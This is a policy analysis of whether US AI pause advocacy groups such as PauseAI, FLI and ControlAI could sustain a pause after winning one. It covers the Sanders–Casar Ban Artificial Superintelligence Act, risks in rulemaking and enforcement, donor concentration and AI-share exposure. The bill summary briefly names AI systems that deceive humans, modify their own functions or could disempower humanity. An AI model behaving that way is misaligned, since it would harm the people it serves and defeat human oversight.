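# Would AI pause advocacy survive winning a pause? Its donors, members and allies

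## What a win would look like and the work it leaves

AI pause advocacy is the campaign to temporarily stop development of the most capable artificial intelligence systems, often called frontier models. Its supporters argue that companies are building systems they cannot reliably control, and that governments need time to write safety rules before companies build more powerful systems. The campaign became widely known in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training the largest models for six months. By September 2026, members of Congress had introduced a bill to impose a pause, with prison sentences for violators.

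After such a bill passed, a pause would still need money, officials and rules, and the companies under it would have good reason to press for its end. Someone would have to supply the lobbying, public attention, lawsuits and votes to keep the pause funded and enforced and to prevent its repeal. Whether today's pause groups could do that depends on their donors, members and allies.

### Company halts, statutes and treaties

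A "pause" can be a company's voluntary halt, a statute or a treaty, and these differ in who can end them.

In a voluntary halt, a developer chooses to stop some of its own work. In September 2026 the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, listed three such promises in a statement promoting a bill he sponsored. Meta had said it would "stop development", OpenAI that it would "halt further development", and Anthropic, in 2023, that it would pause scaling or delay new models, in each case if the technology outran the safeguards. The office complained that none of the three had taken meaningful steps to keep its promise. Whether or not that is fair, a voluntary halt is weak because the company that stops also decides what counts as a reason to stop and when to start again. Much the same is true of the accord that six technology chiefs signed with President Trump that month, which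 relies largely on voluntary measures such as internal and external safety auditors, as the Associated Press reported in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026).

A statute binds every developer within a country's reach, while a treaty binds states, and no treaty of this kind on AI exists. In the United States, the president would have to negotiate the treaty and win the consent of two-thirds of the senators voting. A later president could probably leave it without asking the Senate, as George W. Bush did when he took the country out of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 on six months' notice. Support for a statute can also depend on a treaty. Rep. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, acknowledged to reporters that some people, including some in the tech industry, object to a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement, according to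 Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

A pause in the strict sense is a binding halt on developing AI systems above a stated capability or computing threshold. Only the statute and the treaty meet that definition, and a win means enacting either one. A company's promise or a bill that legislators have only introduced does not count as a win.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

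The most developed proposal for a pause in US law is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Sanders introduced it in the Senate as S. 5493 on September 23, 2026, and Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, a day later. The act would temporarily pause advanced AI and permanently ban superintelligence.

The pause would cover any system whose training takes at least 10²⁵ (ten trillion trillion) integer or floating-point operations. The European Union's AI Act uses the same figure to presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. According to the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system during the pause, or deploy one not yet released. Casar stressed that other AI work could go on. The pause would start at once and end when a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set its safety rules.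 After that, as Stan reported in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (2026), any company that builds or sells advanced AI would need a charter from the department. Developers would have to submit plans before they begin work and get final approval before public release.

The ban has no end date. It covers any system that exceeds human cognitive performance across most domains, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. It also covers systems below superintelligence that have what the sponsors call precursor characteristics, meaning they can help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, or modify their own functions. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar that predates the bill's introduction, included in its definition systems that "match or exceed" human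 performance. By September 23 the sponsors had dropped "match", so a system that only equaled people across the board would no longer qualify on that ground.

Individuals who recklessly break certain provisions could face fines and up to 20 years in prison, and others could be barred from the AI industry for ten years. Companies could face what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty, which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* explains as a legal action that forces a company to dissolve and give up its charter. The sponsors' release, reprinted by the Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, compares the prison terms to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. According to the release, the bill would also commit US foreign policy to seeking a worldwide ban through agreements and export controls.

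Neither bill had become law by early December 2026. The Senate version went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation and the House version to the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform. Both bills lapse when the 119th Congress ends in January 2027, so the sponsors will have to introduce them again.

### The tasks after enactment

Suppose Congress passed the act as written. The pause would begin that day, and so would the process for lifting it.

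The department would need money first. Congress creates an agency in one law and funds it in others, usually a year at a time. A milder House draft, the Great American AI Act, would authorize $100 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2029 for a federal AI standards center, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. A department that reviews each new frontier system and monitors it throughout its life would almost certainly cost more, and opponents could contest the sum every year. Withholding money would not lift the pause, which runs until the department has its staff, but it would leave no inspectors to enforce it. Congress can also forbid particular uses of money, which comes closer to ending a prohibition. In December 2014 it began barring the Justice Department from spending funds to interfere with state medical-marijuana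 programs. The federal prohibition stayed on the books, but prosecutors largely left those programs alone.

The president would next nominate a secretary, and the Senate would vote on the nominee. This can take years. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, but the Senate did not confirm its first director until July 2013, after Republican senators had pledged to block any nominee until Congress curbed the bureau's powers. Similar obstruction would prolong an AI pause. The danger is that a president who wanted to end the pause could quickly fill the posts with people who agreed.

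Those people would then write the rules, which is when opponents could most easily end the pause. US agencies normally publish a proposed rule, take public comments, answer them and issue a final version, which often takes a year or more. A secretary friendly to the industry could finish sooner by writing minimal rules, declare the department fully staffed and end the pause lawfully, without a vote in Congress. Advocates could sue over rules that fell short of the statute, but the companies could resume work during the case unless a judge stopped them. Defending the pause at this stage would mostly take lawyers and engineers who can file detailed comments on a draft rule, and protests outside the Capitol would help much less.

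The pause need not have this weakness. A separate bill that Sanders introduced in March (U.S. Senate, 2026) would stop construction of new data centers until Congress enacts a law that protects the public from the dangers of AI. No secretary could end that moratorium. But Congress could end it with a weak law, and a dispute would follow over whether the law was strong enough to meet the bill's condition.

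Every year the secretary would also adjust the computing threshold. Raising it from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ operations would free every system in between, even though the pause formally remained in force. Leaving it alone would also loosen the pause, more slowly, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability out of less computation. If the computation needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, the threshold would have to drop to about 1.1 × 10²⁴ after two years to cover systems as capable as those it covered at the start. Keeping a pause equally strict therefore takes a new, technically defensible decision every year, against the wishes of the companies. Another Senate bill, S. 2938, starts at 10²⁶ operations and changes the definition only if Congress approves a rule from the secretary of energy, according to the bill-tracking site Congress Docket. That protects the threshold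 from a hostile secretary but also makes it hard for a diligent one to lower it.

Enforcement would also depend on the executive branch. The department would have to find out who is training what, supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and refer cases to federal prosecutors, who would decide whether to bring them. An administration that dislikes a law can stop enforcing it. In February 2025 the acting head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau ordered its staff to stop nearly all work, although the statute behind the bureau had not changed. Outsiders have little remedy in court, since the Supreme Court held in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) that judges should presume they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce. The severe penalties may also discourage enforcement, because a prosecutor will hesitate to seek the dissolution of a large company over a disputed count of operations.

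Companies would meanwhile bring their own lawsuits. They could argue that "most domains" is too vague for a criminal statute, that a ban on training models restricts speech, or that Congress has given a secretary too much power over the threshold. A judge who found one of these arguments likely to succeed could suspend the pause for months or years before any final ruling. The Justice Department would ordinarily defend the law, but it can decline, as it did in 2011 with the Defense of Marriage Act. If it did, pause groups would need money and lawyers to help defend the law.

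Outright repeal is the hardest route because it takes a majority in the House, in practice 60 votes in the Senate, and the president's signature. Opponents would have little need to try it while they could achieve most of the same effect, with far less public notice, through a rule, a threshold or a spending clause.

### Why movements shrink after a win

Movements tend to lose strength just when this slow work begins. John McCarthy and Mayer Zald, in *Resource Mobilization and Social Movements* (1977), treated a movement organization much like a firm, competing with other causes and with private life for its supporters' money and time. Many of those supporters are what McCarthy and Zald called conscience constituents, people who back a cause without standing to gain from it directly. On that account a win is a hazard, because supporters who think the problem is solved will give to a more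 urgent one. Eric Patashnik's *Reforms at Risk* (2008), a study of what became of US reforms after enactment, adds that public attention moves on while the interests that lost keep their lobbyists. Congress closed many tax breaks in 1986 and then spent years adding new ones. Airline deregulation lasted, in Patashnik's analysis, partly because it remade the industry and left few companies willing or able to restore the old system. An AI pause looks more like the tax case, at least in its early years, because it would stop the companies for a time but leave them their engineers, their chips and their reasons to resume.

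### The political setting after the 2026 midterms

Republicans controlled Congress when Sanders and Casar introduced their bill, and an AP report in the Los Angeles Times, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), described it as unlikely to pass. The bill had some support inside the industry, including from a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind. Its sponsors come from the progressive left, and it still needs to find Republican support. According to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, the two wanted Democrats to make it a top priority if the party won Congress.

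Democrats won both chambers on November 3, 2026. A day later Rep. Yassamin Ansari of Arizona, one of the bill's original backers in the House, called for the new majority to put a pause at the top of its agenda, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep*. The rest of the party had not committed to a pause, and in early December the Associated Press found no clear consensus on what a final AI bill should contain. The leading ideas were federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation of frontier models, mandatory incident reports and transparency rules. Some legislators also wanted companies to keep a "kill switch" for their systems. All of these are milder than a pause. Legislators also had not settled whether a federal law should override state ones, which could work against the campaign. The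 Great American AI Act draft would bar states from regulating the development of frontier models, which would prevent any state from imposing a pause.

President Trump is the larger obstacle. He told the UN General Assembly in September that his government would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in". His Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before companies release new models, and the National Law Review's *Tug of War* (2026) describes the administration's position as no preclearance and no permits at any stage from development to distribution. The Sanders bill is built around such permits. Trump could veto it, and an override takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, so a win before his term ends in January 2029 would need either many Republican votes or Trump to change his mind. If Congress did override him, he would still be in charge of the new department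 and would choose the secretary who writes the rules.

### The groups and four measures of their strength

Not all the organizations that might defend a pause want one. PauseAI Global, which Joep Meindertsma founded in the Netherlands in 2023, campaigns through volunteer chapters for an international treaty. PauseAI US, a separate organization led by Holly Elmore, holds protests and lobbies Congress. ControlAI, which began in London, briefs legislators and asks them to support a prohibition on superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute followed its 2023 letter with a 2025 statement calling for a similar prohibition. Pull the Plug is a British protest group that has marched alongside PauseAI. Irreplaceable, a new group, launched a seven-figure campaign in early December 2026 to halt all frontier development, modeled on the nuclear freeze campaign of the 1980s.

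Others press mainly for safety rules. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is the advocacy arm of a San Francisco research nonprofit. Americans for Responsible Innovation lobbies in Washington under Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman. Encode began as a student organization and works on state and federal AI laws. Public First Action, which Carson started with the former Republican congressman Chris Stewart, backs candidates who favor AI safeguards. These groups could be valuable allies in a fight over rules, but a chartering system that lets development resume might satisfy them. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads a similar group, the Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but called for "a more measured approach".

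Whether these groups could do the work described above depends partly on their donors, members, support in both parties, and partners. Donors matter most during rulemaking and litigation, when press coverage fades but a group must still pay salaries and legal bills. Its ability to keep going depends on what share of its income comes from its few largest donors and how long it could operate on the money it already has. Members matter when a hostile clause turns up in a spending bill and legislators must hear from voters within days. A group's ability to respond that quickly depends less on the length of its mailing list than on how much its members give in dues, time and leadership. Support in both parties decides whether a pause can outlast a change of majority or president. Partners such as unions, artists' organizations and child-safety groups have their own members and their own reasons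 to stay in Washington, but a partner that backs only some of the pause campaign's demands may leave once those are met.

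## How dependent the groups are on a few donors

Groups that campaigned for a pause could lose much of their income if they won one. Supporters tend to move on after a win, and the largest donors would be especially likely to do so because they try to put each dollar where it will reduce the most risk. For example, the Skype developer Jaan Tallinn gives away much of his money through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose advisers estimate how much good additional money would do at each applicant, according to the fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). A group that had just won its main demand would probably score lower than it did the year before.

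Small donors probably wouldn't make up for the lost money, because they tend to give when something alarms them. The American Civil Liberties Union raised about $24 million online over one weekend in January 2017, after President Trump's first travel ban. A pause law would reassure people. An attempt to repeal it might alarm them again, but opponents would more likely begin by seeking a higher computing threshold or a weak draft rule, which are hard to explain in a fundraising email.

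Staff would start to leave before the money ran out. An organizer who learned in September that the main grant would end in December would start looking for work right away, and the most employable people would leave first. A group could therefore be at its strongest on the day the pause began but lose its lawyers before the department published a draft rule.

How exposed a group is to such losses depends partly on how many donors would have to change their minds.

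### Measuring donor concentration

Let s₁ be the share of a group's income that comes from one donor, s₂ the share from another, and so on through all n donors. The concentration index H is the sum of the squared shares:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The Herfindahl–Hirschman index, H, is the sum of the squares of each donor's share of a group's income. Economists use the same sum to measure how far a few firms dominate a market. H equals 1 when one donor gives everything and 1/n when n donors give equal amounts. Its inverse, 1/H, is the effective number of donors, meaning the number of equal donors that would produce the same H. Because squaring gives large shares most of the weight, a long list of small donors does little to lower H. If one donor gives 90 percent of a group's income and a hundred others give 0.1 percent each, the group has 101 donors, but H is 0.81 and the effective number is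 1.2.

PauseAI Global had reported about €715,000 in total income by December 2025. Its largest donor was the Future of Life Institute. The next largest were Greg Colbourn (an individual), Conjointly (a survey-research company), Lightspeed Grants (a fast grant program) and the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

| Donor | Amount | Share | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | €423,000 | 0.592 | 0.350 |
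| Greg Colbourn | €95,000 | 0.133 | 0.018 |
| Conjointly | €83,000 | 0.116 | 0.013 |
| Lightspeed Grants | €46,000 | 0.064 | 0.004 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | €9,500 | 0.013 | under 0.001 |
| Everyone else | €58,500 | 0.082 | 0 to 0.007 |

The last row is a range because H depends on how many people gave the remaining €58,500. Their squared shares add almost nothing if there were thousands of them, and 0.007 if there was only one. Either way, H is about 0.39, or 2.6 effective donors. US antitrust agencies call a market highly concentrated when the same index passes 0.18.

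The index does not account for how much money a group receives. Without the institute's €423,000, PauseAI Global would have had an effective number of donors between 4.0 and 4.7 and looked better diversified, but it would have received 59 percent less money. The €292,000 that other donors gave over those years would cover only a little more than one year of the smallest budget PauseAI thinks it can survive on.

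Calculating H this way also assumes that donors decide independently, and these donors do not. Tallinn pays for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, was the main funder of Lightspeed, and sits on the board of the Future of Life Institute. Counting those three as one donor would raise H to 0.48 and lower the effective number of donors to 2.1. That overstates his influence, since he has one of five votes at the institute and most of its money came from someone else. But the donors read the same arguments, know many of the same people, and would all learn of a win on the same day.

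### PauseAI's budgets and runway

In June 2026 PauseAI Global had about four months of funding left and would run out of money in October, according to *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, by its chief executive, Maxime Fournes, and the deputy director of its UK chapter, Matilda da Rui. They estimated that with $300,000 a year, PauseAI could keep its executive team and hold two training conferences annually. With about $1 million a year, it could add regional organizers, a policy director and a fundraiser, and would be "never again one grant away from closing". With about $3.5 million a year, it could put public affairs staff in places such as the UK and the EU, run its first paid campaigns and give its chapters about ten times as much money.

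Da Rui and Fournes say that one of the movement's purposes is to make a policy "durable after it passes." But none of their three budgets, as they describe them, sets aside money for litigation or a reserve. The policy director in the $1 million budget would come closest to doing the work needed after a policy is enacted.

They also put PauseAI's total budget since 2023 at under $600,000, although it had received €715,000, or more than $800,000 at late-2025 exchange rates. They most likely meant money spent, but that would have left at least $200,000, enough for eight months on the survival budget, and the stated runway was four months. PauseAI may have been spending more than the survival budget, since it had hired an executive team and several country organizers after a change of leadership in December 2025, or it may have already promised some of the money to chapters. The foundation's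 first accounts, which cover February 2024 to the end of 2025, should settle the question. They were due by the end of June 2026, according to PauseAI's *Legal Information* page. On the same page, the foundation undertakes to hold no more capital than its planned work reasonably requires, a usual condition of Dutch charity status, so PauseAI Global would find it hard to build an endowment.

Hiring paid staff made PauseAI more capable but also more vulnerable to losing funding. In an older plan, PauseAI listed about €90,000 in the bank and noted that almost everyone worked unpaid, so the group could carry on without new money. Then the Future of Life Institute made its grant, and PauseAI advertised four paid jobs. Since then the group has had to pay salaries every month, and the money for them came from that one donor. Gifts from supporters are much smaller. In December 2025 PauseAI asked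 the public for €21,000 to give ten volunteers €175 a month for a year.

The national chapters now have to raise their own money. PauseAI Global paid for the UK chapter, which costs about £100,000 a year, until the middle of 2026, when the chapter appealed to the public. PauseAI UK reported that it had enough money for about three months at minimal spending and had received about £13,000 in gifts over two months, mostly from people it already knew. At that pace it would raise £78,000 a year, more than three-quarters of its costs. Emergency appeals usually raise the most at the start, so this pace probably will not last. The French chapter is the exception, with paying members who help support its staff.

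Holly Elmore's PauseAI US has three employees and depends on much the same donors. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had given it several smaller advance grants, but gave it nothing in the main round in late 2024. In *AMA PauseAI US needs money* (2024), Elmore wrote that this caught her off guard because the group had hardly needed to raise money until then. The next large grant on record was $200,000 from the Future of Life Institute, one of the few other funders in the field (Future of Life Institute, *PauseAI US*, 2026). When PauseAI US asked the public for $10,000 to buy software for tracking calls to Congress, it raised $6,375 from nine supporters.

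It is unclear whether PauseAI Global found the money to continue past October. Grassroots groups as a whole were still short of money. On November 25, three weeks after Democrats won both chambers of Congress, Gates (2026) described them in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* as very underfunded compared with the rest of the AI safety field, and said new money would help in "weeks, not months". The roundup is partly an appeal, because Vael Gates founded one such group and the organizations wrote most of the summaries themselves. It is still evidence that the better prospects for legislation had not yet brought in much money.

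### The Future of Life Institute and Vitalik Buterin's gift

The Future of Life Institute is by far the richest organization calling for a pause or a prohibition. It spent $46.2 million in 2025, according to its *Finances* page, which draws on its audited statements. Of that, it gave $26.7 million in grants to charitable organizations and spent $6.5 million on outside contractors and professional fees, $5.8 million on media and outreach, and $5.0 million on its own staff. Fournes put its 2024 spending at $17 million, so the total nearly tripled in a year.

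Very little of this came from new donations. The institute did limited fundraising in 2025 and covered the gap from what it calls funds functioning as an endowment, an accounting term for money that a board has chosen to treat as an endowment but may spend at any time. In a true endowment, the donor's terms protect the principal.

Most of the Future of Life Institute's money came from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, whom it calls "our largest donor by far". In 2021 he gave it cryptocurrency worth $665.8 million, according to Longterm Wiki, an online reference on AI risk. That is probably a value on paper, since what the institute received depended on the prices at which it sold. No other gift was nearly as large. By July 2022 the institute had received $1.9 million from Open Philanthropy, a large foundation, and $500,000 from the Survival and Flourishing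 Fund, according to the EA Forum's *Future of Life Institute* entry. The institute has taken more than 1,800 donations since 2014, but if Buterin gave 95 percent of the total, its effective number of donors, weighted by how much each gave, is about 1.1.

Buterin's gift to the institute was unconditional and is complete. He has no part in the institute's decisions and could not take the money back if he lost interest in AI. PauseAI, however, needs the institute to give again. PauseAI Global, PauseAI US and Encode have all had grants from the institute, so if its five directors decided that a pause had solved the most urgent problem, several groups could lose a main source of income in the same year.

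### Tallinn, Coefficient Giving and the better-funded groups

Tallinn is the other large donor who supports outright pause campaigners. He was expected to give $34.92 million through the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round, according to the fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025). The fund also listed applicants' unmet needs there, hoping that other donors would help. Zvi (2025), a blogger who has advised the fund on three rounds, explains in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* that many good applicants were outgrowing what it could support. For 2026, the fund's *SFF-2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* estimated $10 million to $20 million for the main track, with results due in September. The lower figure need not mean a cut, because there are separate tracks for projects on fairness and freedom. But a group that fails in one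 main round may wait a year for the next, far longer than PauseAI Global's runway in June.

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, has much more money but spends most of its AI budget on other things. In October 2026 it gave $22.7 million to Epoch AI, a research institute that measures AI progress, according to Epoch AI's *Our Funding* page. That would cover PauseAI's survival budget for about 75 years. Coefficient Giving is not among PauseAI Global's five largest donors, and a successful pause campaign might not change its priorities much. Its next wave of money depends on AI companies listing their shares, as Stan reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026).

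It does support some of the groups that press for safety rules. By 2025 it had given Americans for Responsible Innovation large grants for both charitable work and lobbying, so that group probably depends heavily on one funder too. Encode had a fairly large grant from the Future of Life Institute and a smaller one from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund was looking for donors in 2025. Replying to comments on the June appeal, Fournes put ControlAI's budget at roughly ten times PauseAI's, which would mean a few million dollars a year.

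None of these figures is enough to calculate H. Groups that lobby heavily often register under section 501(c)(4) of the US tax code, which lets them keep their donors' names private. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* reports that Public First Action, also a 501(c)(4), sent super PACs at least $5.5 million from donors it does not name. A 501(c)(4)'s tax return shows its total income, but can be filed more than ten months after the year ends. If a donor left after a win in early 2027, outsiders might not see the fall in income until late 2028.

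### Why foundations avoid groups that lobby

Tax law further limits the money available for lobbying. A US charity under section 501(c)(3) can take tax-deductible gifts but may do only limited lobbying. Under the test that many charities elect, it may spend 20 percent of its first $500,000 on lobbying, 15 percent of the next $500,000 and smaller shares after that. Only a quarter of that allowance may go on urging the public to contact legislators. A charity with a $1 million budget could spend $175,000 on lobbying, including about $44,000 on public appeals. Volunteers' unpaid time does not count toward these limits, which helps groups such as PauseAI US.

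A 501(c)(4) can lobby as much as it likes, but its donors get no deduction. A private foundation faces a penalty tax if it earmarks a grant for lobbying. If it gives to a 501(c)(4) for any other purpose, it must investigate the group beforehand, sign an agreement on how the group will use the money and collect reports afterward. Many foundations decide this isn't worth the trouble. Donor-advised funds, the accounts into which people put money for charity before choosing who gets it, and corporate matching programs often don't allow gifts to 501(c)(4)s. Together these sources supply about 38 percent of US giving. Most of the money for lobbying must therefore come from individuals who can do without the deduction, which favors the very rich and keeps the number of large donors small.

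These rules would hinder a campaign to enact a pause more than efforts to defend one before an agency or a court. For tax purposes, lobbying means trying to influence legislation. Comments on a proposed rule and lawsuits against a weak one do not count, so a foundation could pay for both through a charity. The limits would apply again whenever opponents tried to weaken the pause through a spending bill or an amendment.

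### The closure of the Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, closed in 2025 after about two years because it ran out of money. Its staff had written a model law that would have required licenses for advanced systems, had independent auditors evaluate them, and given the government emergency powers. The scheme resembled the charters in the Sanders bill. The center held 406 meetings with congressional staff and eight briefings, and persuaded three offices to change draft bills. It endorsed legislation from both parties and had good relations with offices of both.

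Former staff blame both the center and its funders. The center hired too fast, put people in roles that did not suit them and lost two founding members after disagreements over direction. Former staff argue that funders set too high a bar for advocacy, partly because they feared a clumsy campaign would make AI safety a partisan issue and partly because many of them came from research and trusted it more. By the former staff's estimate, advocacy received less than 3 percent of AI safety funding. People close to the funders answered that the center's mistakes mattered most. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had backed the center and other advocates, which supports their view, or at least shows that donors were not opposed to advocacy in principle.

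The center never won a pause, so its closure is weak evidence about whether donors leave after a win. It is better evidence of what is lost when a group closes. Staff left internal documents for any successor, but a successor would still have to earn the trust of congressional offices from the beginning. Former staff say no other advocacy group was working on a comparably detailed legal framework when the center closed. If a similar group closed while the new department was writing its rules, the campaign would lose the people best able to judge those rules.

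### How patrons change movements

Patrons can also influence what a movement asks for. In *Channeling Black Insurgency* (1986), J. Craig Jenkins and Craig Eckert studied foundation support for the US civil rights movement from the 1950s to 1980. The foundations mostly gave more after mass action had begun, and they favored moderate organizations with professional staffs. Jenkins and Eckert argued that the money channeled the movement away from local protest and toward lobbying, lawsuits and administration. They did not blame the grants for the movement's decline, which had other causes.

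This partly helps defenders of an enacted pause, because lobbying and lawsuits are much of what they would need. But a professional organization may have no members to call on when Congress takes up a spending clause that would undermine the pause.

In the 1920s the NAACP devoted much of its effort to stopping lynching and mob violence. It was short of money, and the Garland Fund, a left-wing foundation, offered to pay for legal work centered on education. In *The Price of Civil Rights* (2019), Megan Ming Francis argues that the fund used this leverage to shift the NAACP's agenda from racial violence to school segregation, which she calls movement capture. The legal historian John Fabian Witt disputed this in a published exchange with Francis in 2021, arguing that NAACP leaders had their own strategy and used the fund to pay for it. James Weldon Johnson, who led the NAACP for most of the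 1920s, also sat on the fund's board, which fits Witt's account better than one in which outsiders imposed terms.

After a pause is enacted, a funder might prefer a quick set of safety standards to a long halt. A group that got 59 percent of its income from that funder would find it hard to object. Even without a threat, its directors would know that refusing might put next year's salaries at risk. PauseAI has some protection, because its demand is in its name and members would notice if it changed. Its main donor, the Future of Life Institute, also wants a prohibition on superintelligence, so the two are unlikely to disagree before a pause is won. Afterward, they could disagree about which safety rules justify lifting it, and the institute would be free to stop funding PauseAI.

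### Whether an endowment is safer than small gifts

A large endowment may still defend a pause better than many small donations, because gifts from the public will rise and fall with public interest in AI. The Future of Life Institute spent $46.2 million in a year when it hardly asked for money. It could keep paying engineers to calculate a new computing threshold long after the subject had left the news, and few small donors would choose to pay for that. Jack Walker's *The Origins and Maintenance of Interest Groups in America* (1983), based on a survey of national associations, found that most citizen groups had needed patrons to get started and that many still relied on them. Dependence on rich donors is thus ordinary among lasting advocacy groups, though Walker surveyed only groups that had survived.

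To keep spending at its 2025 rate of $46.2 million a year indefinitely, the institute would need an endowment of about $924 million, assuming a 5 percent return after inflation. That is more than the reported value of Buterin's entire gift. If the institute still had all $665.8 million and earned nothing on it, the money would last about 14 years at that rate. The true balance must be lower because the institute has been spending from it, though investment gains may have made up some of the difference. But even if the money lasted only seven years from 2027, it would cover the first rules, the first round of lawsuits and the presidential elections of 2028 and 2032.

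The smaller groups have no such reserves and would depend on the institute continuing to make grants. If its directors cut spending to make the endowment last, the $26.7 million in grants would be the easiest item to reduce, because the institute could do so without dismissing any of its own staff. The groups that train volunteers and organize calls to Congress could then lose their funding while the institute remained secure.

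## Donors and election money tied to AI companies

Some of the money for AI safety advocacy comes from AI companies, their staff and their investors. A pause would probably lower the value of AI shares, so it could shrink these donors' wealth just when advocates needed to pay lawyers and lobbyists to defend the pause. Even a group with dozens of donors could lose much of its income at once if those donors all held AI shares.

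### What a fall in AI shares would do to a group's income

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a group takes in $1 million a year and gets 60 percent of it from people whose wealth is mostly AI shares. Congress enacts a pause, and the shares lose half their value. If these donors give in proportion to their wealth, their gifts fall from $600,000 to $300,000. The other donors still give $400,000, so the group loses 30 percent of its income. In general:

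loss = (share of income from AI shareholders) × (fall in share price) × (responsiveness of giving to wealth)

Responsiveness is 1 for a donor who halves their gifts when their wealth halves. It would be higher for an engineer who has a mortgage to pay first, and close to zero for a billionaire who gives away a small part of a fortune. The group would lose 45 percent of its income if responsiveness were 1.5, and 6 percent if it were 0.2.

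If the other donors thought the problem was solved and cut their gifts by a fifth, the group's income would fall to $620,000. If it had four months of spending in reserve and didn't reduce its spending, it would run out of money in about ten and a half months, and a federal rule often takes longer than that to finish.

Shares would fall as the bill gained votes, before the president signed it, so donors would lose some of their wealth during the campaign to pass it. If the new department later seemed likely to end the pause early, shares would rise, and they would recover some of that wealth while the pause was failing.

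The 50 percent fall is hypothetical. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would stop new training and new releases, but companies could keep selling existing models. A company with a popular model would keep its revenue, spend less on training and face no newer rival during the pause. But investors in AI companies are paying mainly for growth. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, expected a stock market value of $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion, according to Sataua (2026), *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*. That is 22 to 30 times a year's revenue at its third-quarter rate. Anthropic has also promised to buy roughly $800 billion of computing, according to Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's filing to sell shares to the public. It would presumably still owe much of that money during a pause.

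The group would be much safer if its donors had sold their shares before the fall:

| What the AI shareholders did before enactment | Their gifts | Other gifts | Group's income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept all their shares | $300,000 | $400,000 | $700,000 |
| Sold half | $450,000 | $400,000 | $850,000 |
| Sold all | $600,000 | $400,000 | $1,000,000 |

A donor who has sold their shares also no longer has a financial reason to want the pause to end. Giving the shares to a donor-advised fund works equally well if the fund sells them immediately, but many of these funds give only to charities.

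Refusing gifts from AI shareholders would not remove the risk entirely. AI companies and their suppliers, including the chipmaker Nvidia, make up a large part of the US stock market, so an endowment in an ordinary index fund would also lose money.

### Which donors own AI shares

Some of the largest donors to AI safety have invested in AI companies. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune supplies most of Coefficient Giving's money, took part. Either may have sold or given away shares since. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) reports that the two men jointly paid for the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round. The fund recommended $63.13 million in grants, more than twice the upper end of its estimate, with $34.10 million from Tallinn and $29.03 million from Moskovitz.

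Coefficient Giving has tried to keep its policy grants from depending on how AI companies perform. When it or Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, invests in an AI company, it now donates the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation by default. The malaria charity would then bear the loss if the shares fell. The arrangement covers the two organizations' investments, which may not include shares that Moskovitz bought himself years ago.

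Anthropic's seven founders could become far larger donors than either man. They have pledged to give away 80 percent of their shares, worth about $79.4 billion at the latest private price. Anthropic's filing describes the pledges as voluntary and revocable, and the founders have not decided when or to whom they will give. Even if the price halved, the pledged shares would be worth almost $40 billion, about 630 times what Public First, the main election network for AI safeguards, reported spending on the midterms. The founders could therefore keep funding advocacy after a crash, but it is unclear whether they would want to.

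The timing of the share sale matters more for ordinary staff. Anthropic published its filing on October 26, 2026 and planned to list its shares around Thanksgiving. Employees usually have to wait about six months after a listing before they can sell freely. Trump would probably veto a pause, so one is unlikely before 2029, and most staff would have time to sell first. Some will keep their shares anyway, out of loyalty or because they expect the price to rise.

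By the end of March 2026, Anthropic's staff had made 302 donations to political campaigns, worth more than $880,000, according to Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms*. The average donor gave $12,500, which implies about 70 donors. OpenAI's staff gave more than $300,000, and many of the largest donors appeared to work on safety. Candidates can spend these donations on staff and rallies, while super PACs can spend unlimited amounts on elections but must work independently of campaigns. In April, Anthropic also formed a conventional political action committee, to which each employee may give up to $5,000 a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026).

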